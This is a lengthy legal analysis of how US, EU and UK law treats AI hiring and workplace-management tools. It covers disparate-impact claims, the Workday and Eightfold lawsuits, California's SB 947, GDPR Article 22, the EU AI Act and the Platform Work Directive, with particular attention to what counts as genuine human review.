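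Most biased tools contain no such rule. The law that applies to them dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had little to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions were no defence. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

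The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) and argues that the EEOC misapplies them. To illustrate these steps, suppose a CV-scoring tool deducts points for gaps in employment and passes 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for an accounting job.

First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Figures for the workforce as a whole are not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other staff were white, and the Supreme Court told them to identify which hiring practice was responsible. With the CV tool, an expert could rescore the same applications without the deduction. If the women's pass rate rose to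 55% and the men's stayed at 60%, the deduction would account for 15 points of the original 20-point gap.

Many models cannot be separated this way because thousands of features affect the score together. Under Title VII, if an applicant demonstrates that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The statute defines neither phrase. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, describe three types of evidence. An employer can show that people with higher scores do the job better (criterion-related validity), that the test samples the work itself, as a bookkeeping exercise does (content validity), or that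 it measures a characteristic important to the job (construct validity). To defend the deduction, this employer would want evidence that accountants with career gaps perform worse. A vendor's study of salespeople at another company would not help much.

If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Here the obvious alternative is the same tool without the deduction. A practice backed by good evidence can therefore be lawful even if it produces a larger gap than an illegal practice with no evidence behind it.

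An employer that finds a disparity also has to be careful how it removes it. New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. The bonus for under-represented groups that worked best in the Princeton and Chicago hiring game would therefore be very hard to defend in the United States. Dropping an irrelevant feature for everybody before the tool goes live is much safer, and the Court in *Ricci* accepted that employers may consider fairness to all groups when they design a test.

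### How age and disability law differ

Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. Under federal age law, an employer can justify a practice that disadvantages older people by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer doesn't have to show business necessity, and the applicant cannot win by pointing to a better alternative. A preference for recent training in a programming language could pass this test even if it excluded many people over 50.

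Courts also disagree on whether job applicants, and not just employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact. Federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago ruled in 2016 and 2019 that they cannot, but the judge in the Workday case ruled in March 2026 that they can. Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments against such claims "sketchy" and notes that applicants have brought them for years. That seems too dismissive, since two appeals courts had already ruled the way Workday wanted. In July, the judge refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. For now, a rejected 58-year-old applicant may be able to bring this federal claim in San Francisco but not in Chicago.

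Disability law is more favourable to the applicant. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability, unless the employer can show that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the effect on one person is enough, an applicant whose tremor lowered her score in a timed game doesn't need pass rates for everyone with a tremor, which probably don't exist. She may have a separate claim if she asked for an untimed version and the employer refused a reasonable accommodation.

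### The Justice Department's opinion

Since 2025, the federal government has been pulling back from enforcing disparate impact claims. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that an April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give these claims low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional.

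Its argument starts from the rule that government may not discriminate by race, or push private employers into doing so. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, the office argues, so employers who fear a lawsuit will adjust their decisions until the numbers look right. In its view, the only disparate impact claims that avoid this problem are those that help to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The office then proposes three limits on claims under Title VII:

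- **A weaker test of business necessity.** The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.
- **Stricter proof of causation.** Applicants must identify the practice and plausibly allege that it caused the disparity when they first file the case, then prove it later.
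- **A better alternative, proved in detail.** The alternative must serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the applicant loses.

These limits would change the outcome for the accounting tool. The employer could plausibly argue that an unbroken work history suggests reliability, and would not need data to prove it. The applicant would have to explain how the tool caused the disparity before she had seen any of its records. A claim about a tool like the one Amazon abandoned, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", would have a better chance because it is hard to think of a business reason for doing that.

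The office also objects to the burden of the guidelines. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a study of criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. This is a fair complaint about a document written in 1978, and a small employer could hardly meet such demands without a consultant. But the guidelines call for validation only where a procedure has an adverse impact. The office replies that an employer often won't know whether there is one until it checks, and it objects to the checking too because that brings race into the employer's decisions. It even regards race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer takes a legal risk if it drops a feature because it disadvantages Black applicants, which is hard to reconcile with what the Court accepted in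 *Ricci*.

The weakest part of the opinion is its treatment of the 1991 Act. One of the Act's stated purposes was to restore the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but the opinion's standard of "rational, convenient, or helpful" is lower than even the one in *Wards Cove*. On alternatives, Congress told courts to apply the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision, yet the office cites that decision for its rule on cost. *Griggs* is also a problem for the opinion, because the employer lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The office answers that the finding was doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect.

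The constitutional concern has more support. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court left open whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection, and in a 2015 housing case it warned that liability based on statistics alone could lead to quotas. The current Court may well adopt some of these limits, but it has not done so for Title VII.

### What the opinion changes

According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, and is neither a court ruling nor an amendment to the statute. Judges may find its reasoning persuasive or ignore it. Rejected applicants can still bring their own claims under Title VII and state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

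Applicants lose more in practice than this suggests. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, whereas a rejected applicant has to get a lawsuit under way before she can ask for them. With the agency no longer pursuing these cases, fewer people will be able to prove a disparity that does exist.

The EEOC has begun to act on the opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old on 30 June, and that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Withdrawal would remove the document that contains the four-fifths rule and the validation standards, but only Congress or the courts can change the three steps, which are in the statute. Employers would still have to justify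 their tools in court, with less official advice on how to do it.

Fourteen state attorneys general took the opposite approach in guidance they issued in September 2026, and they enforce state laws that the federal opinion does not affect. An employer that hires nationally therefore can't safely stop monitoring for disparate impact, even though the federal government no longer prioritizes it.

The opinion also takes no position on federal age discrimination law. The Office of Legal Counsel explains in a footnote that age does not raise the same constitutional problem as race. The most advanced claims in the largest American lawsuit over a hiring tool are federal age discrimination claims.

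### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The equivalent wrong in British and EU law is indirect discrimination. A rule or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. There is no fixed ratio for deciding whether the disadvantage is large enough.

The British rule on causation suits opaque software well. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), minority ethnic and older civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. They had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves. The employer then had to justify the test. An applicant who can show unequal pass rates from a CV-screening tool would likewise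 not have to identify which feature caused them.

### Is the vendor liable too?

An employer stays responsible for hiring decisions it hands to software. Connecticut's SB 5 makes this explicit. Since 1 October 2026, the law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The central issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether the vendor is also liable.

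Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour, so he infers that software made the decision. He also alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and drew on pymetrics, the game-based tests that Bommasani and colleagues later studied.

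In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it sells software and is not an employer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead because federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether it does that work with people or with software.

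The judge set a limit with the example of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others.

She also gave a practical reason for the rule. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. The employers lack intent, so if the vendor is not covered, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

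Mobley lost on other points. The judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it screened existing applicants rather than finding candidates for employers. Vendors of newer hiring agents, which do search for candidates, may find that theory harder to defeat.

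On 16 May, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, in which people who say the same practice harmed them can opt in to a single case. The court treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy and held that the system's effect on applicants over 40 was a common issue, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations.

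On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law from people who live outside the state, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Under Californian precedent, an agent such as Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris. Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma according to the trade publication HR Dive, argue that the software had inferred her health problems from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

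All of these rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anybody.

The plaintiffs are also seeking class action status for several groups of applicants. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) covers the request on behalf of Black applicants. Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that the three challenged features came from two companies, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that no evidence shows the tools scored most of the people who joined. A hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

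One of its points could seriously weaken the case. The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants fare equally badly without the feature, it may not be the cause. But the declarations come only from people who were unhappy with their results, so they can't show whether the feature changed applicants' odds. Testing that would require the ages and results of all applicants, and Workday says the data handed over in the case contains no ages.

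### Scores as consumer reports

The claims in *Kistler v. Eightfold* do not depend on proving discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which sells recruiting software, in a California state court in January 2026. They allege that it collects information about applicants from sources beyond their applications, scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likely fit for a job, and sends the scores to employers, who may reject the lowest-scoring applicants before a person reviews them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

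The plaintiffs argue that such a score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for governing credit checks. The Act also covers reports about a person's character or personal characteristics that companies supply for employment decisions. An employer must tell the applicant about the report and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights, and she can dispute mistakes with the company that compiled it. A company that wilfully breaks these rules can owe each person between $100 and $1,000 without proof of financial loss, so the total could be very large for a vendor that scores millions of people.

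Much depends on whether Eightfold assembles information about people to supply reports to others, as a credit bureau does, or only processes an employer's own files, which would make it more like a maker of spreadsheet software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator in this area, advised in 2024 that hiring scores could count as consumer reports, but withdrew the advice in May 2025.

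If the plaintiffs win, oversight could change considerably, even for tools with no bias. Applicants would see the information behind a score before the rejection became final, and they are often the only people who know when that information is wrong.

### Does a human reviewer protect the employer or vendor?

Both rely on the reviewer in their defence. Workday told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its tools are designed for human oversight. But American discrimination statutes do not exempt decisions that a person approved. A reviewer can help the defence only if what they did changed the facts of the case.

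If recruiters follow the accounting tool in every case, its 60% and 40% pass rates are also the employer's. If they read all the files and override enough scores to bring the two rates together, little disparity remains to support a claim. Reviewing only the people who passed leaves the gap in pass rates in place. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a higher share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the balanced final result was no defence against claims from people who had failed the test. An employer is in much the same position if a recruiter builds a balanced shortlist only from the candidates a tool recommends.

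Human discretion may do more to prevent a group lawsuit than to defeat an individual one. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions in their own ways. Workday similarly argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. In the 2025 order, the court provisionally rejected this argument.

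Evidence that the employer's staff really control the decision gives a vendor a stronger argument against liability, because the agency theory depends on the employer having delegated part of that decision. The same evidence makes the employer's own responsibility clearer. The vendor's argument is weaker if recruiters rarely look at low-scoring applicants, as in the ICO's case study of a manager who only glanced at red-rated candidates.

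Monitoring outcomes can help or hurt an employer's defense against a discrimination claim. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to such claims. An employer can point to its testing and corrections in court, but if it finds a disparity and doesn't correct it, it has created evidence against itself. Bussing acknowledges this risk but still advises employers to audit their results, with a lawyer involved to protect the findings, because it is cheaper to find a problem before a lawsuit than during one.

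### Wages, leave and retaliation

Some results are illegal regardless of how they affect different groups. Under US federal wage law, an employer must pay for work that it requires or allows, and breaks of 20 minutes or less generally count as working time. Software that pays only for keyboard activity can break this rule on every timesheet. If it removes ten six-minute pauses a day, a worker earning $20 an hour loses $100 over a five-day week. The employer owes this money regardless of what it or the worker intended. A reviewer can find the error by comparing the hours paid with the hours worked.

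The Family and Medical Leave Act forbids employers to count protected leave against someone in decisions about discipline or promotion, or to record it as an absence under an attendance policy. An output target that is not lowered to account for four weeks of parental leave can therefore be illegal as well as unfair. The Meta employees' allegations about productivity scores and layoffs are similar.

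An Italian court has found a similar system discriminatory. The food delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders partly on reliability and let those with higher rankings book shifts earlier. A rider who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time lost points, whatever the reason. In December 2020, a court in Bologna held that this discriminated against riders who had gone on strike, because the system treated a strike like any other absence. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the unions that had sued.

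American law also prohibits retaliation against workers who report discrimination or organise with colleagues, but the worker generally has to prove that this activity was the reason for the punishment. That is difficult if the decision came from a score. If managers gave workers lower ratings after they complained, a tool trained on those ratings could learn to do the same. A senior manager's approval of the decision would not necessarily protect the employer. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about supervisors hostile to an employee's military service, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased report leads to a dismissal, even if the final decision-maker has no bias. No comparable ruling yet exists for a report written by software, so a reviewer who sees a low rating soon after a complaint should find out where the rating came from before acting on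 it.

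## What human review does the law require?

Few laws require an employer to have a person check an AI tool's output before acting on it, and those laws differ in what triggers the duty. Some apply only when software decides alone, so an employer can avoid them by adding a reviewer. Others apply when the employer relies heavily on the output, or whenever it uses such a tool. Employers don't always know which of these situations they are in, as the ICO found in Britain.

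### Discipline and dismissal in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee. Its definition of an automated decision system includes any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and assists or replaces human judgement. The definition excludes calculators and databases, but a formula that rates warehouse workers by speed can qualify even if it isn't sold as AI.

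The employer's duties depend on how much it relies on a system's output. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or concludes the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. An employer that treats the output as one minor factor among several has no duty to arrange a review.

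The statute doesn't define "primarily". Suppose a warning from the software leads a manager to consider dismissing a worker, which he would never have done otherwise, but he speaks to her and reads her file before deciding. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the employer relied primarily on the warning. The burden of proof makes this ambiguity riskier for the employer. Once the enforcing authority shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. That will be hard without a record of what the reviewer looked at and why they agreed with the system.

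The weakest part of the law is what it accepts as corroboration. The reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". CDF Labor Law, an employers' law firm, tells managers in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that they will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews, but the statute lists these only as examples of what the reviewer may use.

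Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner was idle for four hours in a week. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds the same four hours and approves the dismissal. This check would catch an addition error or another worker's data in her file, but it would not reveal that a conveyor belt had broken down or that the employer had agreed to extra breaks for a medical condition. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares this to checking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers. The comparison fairly describes the legal minimum, although a reviewer who suspects that the log leaves something out can call the output incomplete, which prevents the employer from using it.

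When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must give her a separate written notice in plain language. In the notice, the employer must disclose that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name someone she can contact and tell her that it may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used. An earlier version of the bill would have given her a copy of the last twelve months of that data, which would have made a wrong entry much easier to find. The final law gives her no right to appeal to a second reviewer.

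### Who can enforce SB 947

Reports conflict on whether workers can sue under the law. Earlier versions allowed it, including the one introduced in February, which Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) describes. Legislators then deleted the clause that would have let workers sue for damages. Forkast reported in September 2026 that workers could sue.

The enacted text assigns enforcement to California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also described it as giving individuals no right to sue under it (no "private right of action"). A worker can complain to the Labor Commissioner, but she depends on officials to take up her case.

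Workers may still be able to enforce SB 947 through California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for certain penalties under the Labor Code. SB 947 is part of that code, carries a civil penalty and does not mention the older Act. Workers' lawyers may well try this route, and a court would then have to decide whether the Act allows it.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that wrongly dismissed 300 people would owe $150,000, which is not much for a large company. Other remedies could cost more. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement as a possible remedy.

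### What SB 947 leaves out

SB 947 protects employees, not job applicants, and its duty to review covers only discipline and dismissal. An employer can let a tool screen CVs and reject applicants, set pay, or allocate shifts without triggering any duty under the law.

Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" in most of the bill and removed "deactivation", the term platforms use for closing a driver's account, from the main duties. The law therefore probably doesn't protect app drivers who count as independent contractors under Californian law. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also exempts some aircraft, space and defence work where federal law or a federal contract requires the system.

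### The veto of the 2025 version

The 2025 bill, SB 7, would have gone further by requiring employers to tell employees and job applicants in writing that they used AI in employment decisions, according to the employers' law firm Ogletree Deakins. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his message, published in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also disliked its limit on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because ratings can help an employer reward good staff. He wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked before adding new ones.

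The 2026 bill dropped the advance notice and kept only the notice after a decision, as Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) explains. The final text lists online customer reviews among the evidence that can corroborate an output. This concession means a prejudiced customer can affect both the score and the evidence used to check it.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill with the Teamsters, declared victory. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, called the new laws a start on guardrails that "ensure human control over this technology". *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who called the laws a breakthrough but thought much remained to be done. According to SmarterArticles, Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco,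 pointed out the lack of private enforcement to the Guardian.

Employers had opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI's effect on employment in California*, a lobbyist for an association of local public agencies said the group had asked the sponsors for examples of public employers abusing these tools and received none.

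Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer, told the Guardian that the new laws "have teeth" but that it was unrealistic to expect employers to go through many steps for each tool. Her complaint applies more to California's rules as a whole than to SB 947, which requires no review or notice from an employer that doesn't rely primarily on a tool. CDF Labor Law advises employers to list every tool that scores or ranks workers, train the reviewers, document each review and check that vendors will supply the data. These steps also help with monitoring outcomes, which SB 947 does not require.

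### California's privacy and civil rights rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision tools cover hiring, pay, promotion, work allocation and dismissal. Businesses that already use such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to companies subject to the state's consumer privacy act, which are mostly larger ones, but not to public employers.

These rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without "human involvement". The definition of human involvement is more demanding than anything in SB 947. The reviewer must:

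- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who glances at a red rating before rejecting an applicant does not meet this standard, because they haven't analysed anything else. The reviewer who checked only the scanner log probably wouldn't meet it either, although the same check might satisfy SB 947.

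An employer that fails the test may still use the output, but it has to notify people before it uses the tool, explain on request how the tool produced the result, and let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For hiring, it can refuse the opt-out without offering an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

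California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, do not require anyone to review an output. They prohibit discrimination through a system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so an employer cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which leaves time to monitor outcomes.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

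Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and so does rejection for a job. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

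An employer can make such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a poor basis in employment because an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse. Contractual necessity is more promising for employers. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 give the example of a popular vacancy with tens of thousands of applications, where automated sifting may be the only practical way to draw up a shortlist. An employer that relies on contractual necessity or consent must still let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result.

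So Article 22 does not always require a review before a rejection. It makes a review available afterwards to people who ask for one.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, employers may try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. The guidelines tried to prevent this by requiring more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Ben Wagner, an academic cited by SmarterArticles, called the practice "quasi-automation" in 2019 and warned that rules written for purely automated decisions do not cover it. European courts have since narrowed this loophole in two ways.

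### When a score is itself the decision

The first is to treat the score as the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

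In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score automatically is an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the credit agency could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR and the bank could not explain a calculation it had not seen.

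The same gap exists in hiring. When a vendor marks an applicant "do not recommend" and the employer rejects almost everyone with that mark, their roles are much like those of SCHUFA and the bank. The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning is not specific to loans. It could make a recruitment vendor directly responsible for an automated decision even though someone at the employer sends the rejection.

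The test also depends on how employers use the score in practice, whatever their written policy. It is hard to argue that recruiters draw strongly on the score if they interview a third of low-scoring applicants after reading their CVs, but easy if they interview one in a thousand. An employer can tell how strongly its recruiters draw on the score by counting how often they override it.

In February 2025, the Court decided a second case, about an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Houston teachers had no comparable right. Under the ruling, a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or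 court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

### The drivers in Amsterdam

Dutch judges also narrowed the loophole by examining whether the human involvement was real. Drivers, most of them British, sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam with help from a union and a workers' data rights group. Some had lost their Uber accounts after software flagged possible fraud.

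Uber argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases before closing the accounts. In March 2021, the district court accepted this and held that the decisions were not solely automated. In April 2023, the court of appeal disagreed. Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first.

Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings when it classified a ride as invalid. In 2021, the district court treated these deductions as automated decisions because no person took part. Each deduction could be small for an individual driver, which suggests that a decision can count as significant without ending someone's job.

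Under both the Uber ruling and SB 947, the employer must prove that its review was genuine. The outcome may depend on ordinary records of who reviewed the case, what they opened, whether they contacted the worker and how often they disagreed with the software. The Amsterdam judgments bind only the parties, and courts elsewhere in the EU may be less demanding.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act covers AI tools whether or not a person takes part in the decision. It classifies most tools for recruiting, promoting, dismissing, monitoring and evaluating people as "high-risk", along with tools that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Its duties for these tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them until 2 December 2027. In the meantime, employers in the EU must still follow the GDPR and discrimination law.

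Article 14 is mainly about design, and it binds the vendor. The vendor must build the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the person who oversees it must be able to:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
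- stop the tool safely.

For a CV-screening tool, this means at least that the recruiter can see why an applicant got a low score and can move the applicant forward anyway. A list of only the applicants who passed would make both impossible. A "stop" button matters more for an agent that is already sending messages to candidates.

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A junior recruiter who has to ask permission for every override lacks that authority. Support is arguably inadequate if a manager with the authority to override gets only a minute for each case, although the Act sets no minimum time.

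The employer must also monitor the tool by following the vendor's instructions for use. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the national authority and suspend the tool's use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the vendor. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could be one.

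Article 26 comes closest in European law to requiring outcome monitoring, but it does not tell employers to compare selection rates between groups. If the vendor's instructions don't mention such a comparison, an employer could follow them carefully and never find a disparity. Employers who control the tool's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months, so an applicant who brings a claim a year later may find that the logs have been deleted.

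Before using a high-risk tool at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell applicants and workers when it uses such a tool to make, or help make, decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in it. An employer that breaches its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

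Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not require anyone to approve each employment decision before it takes effect. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of remote biometric identification. An employer could have a well-trained person supervise a tool that automatically rejects thousands of applicants. This could comply with the AI Act and still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody took part in the individual rejections.

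### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter about the most important decisions. It covers people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and its main rules on automated systems protect the self-employed as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can ask the platform to review the decision, and it must send a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of its decision on the review or, if it can't, compensate her.

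The directive also requires platforms to evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment across many workers. They must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must change the system or stop using it where necessary. They must employ enough people to do this work, give them the authority to override decisions, and not punish them for using that authority. Few other laws address the possibility that reviewers may fear for their jobs if they often override the software.

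A platform courier in Lyon therefore has stronger rights in this respect than a warehouse worker in the same city whose employer is not a platform. The contrast with California is even sharper, because SB 947 seems to leave out the app drivers the European directive was designed to protect.

### Britain after the 2025 reform

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, lets employers make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or union membership.

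The safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The employer must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail, but anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, such as predicting someone's performance from personal data. The regulator, the ICO, considers glancing at red-rated candidates to be rubber-stamping, and it is likely to apply the test in the same way.

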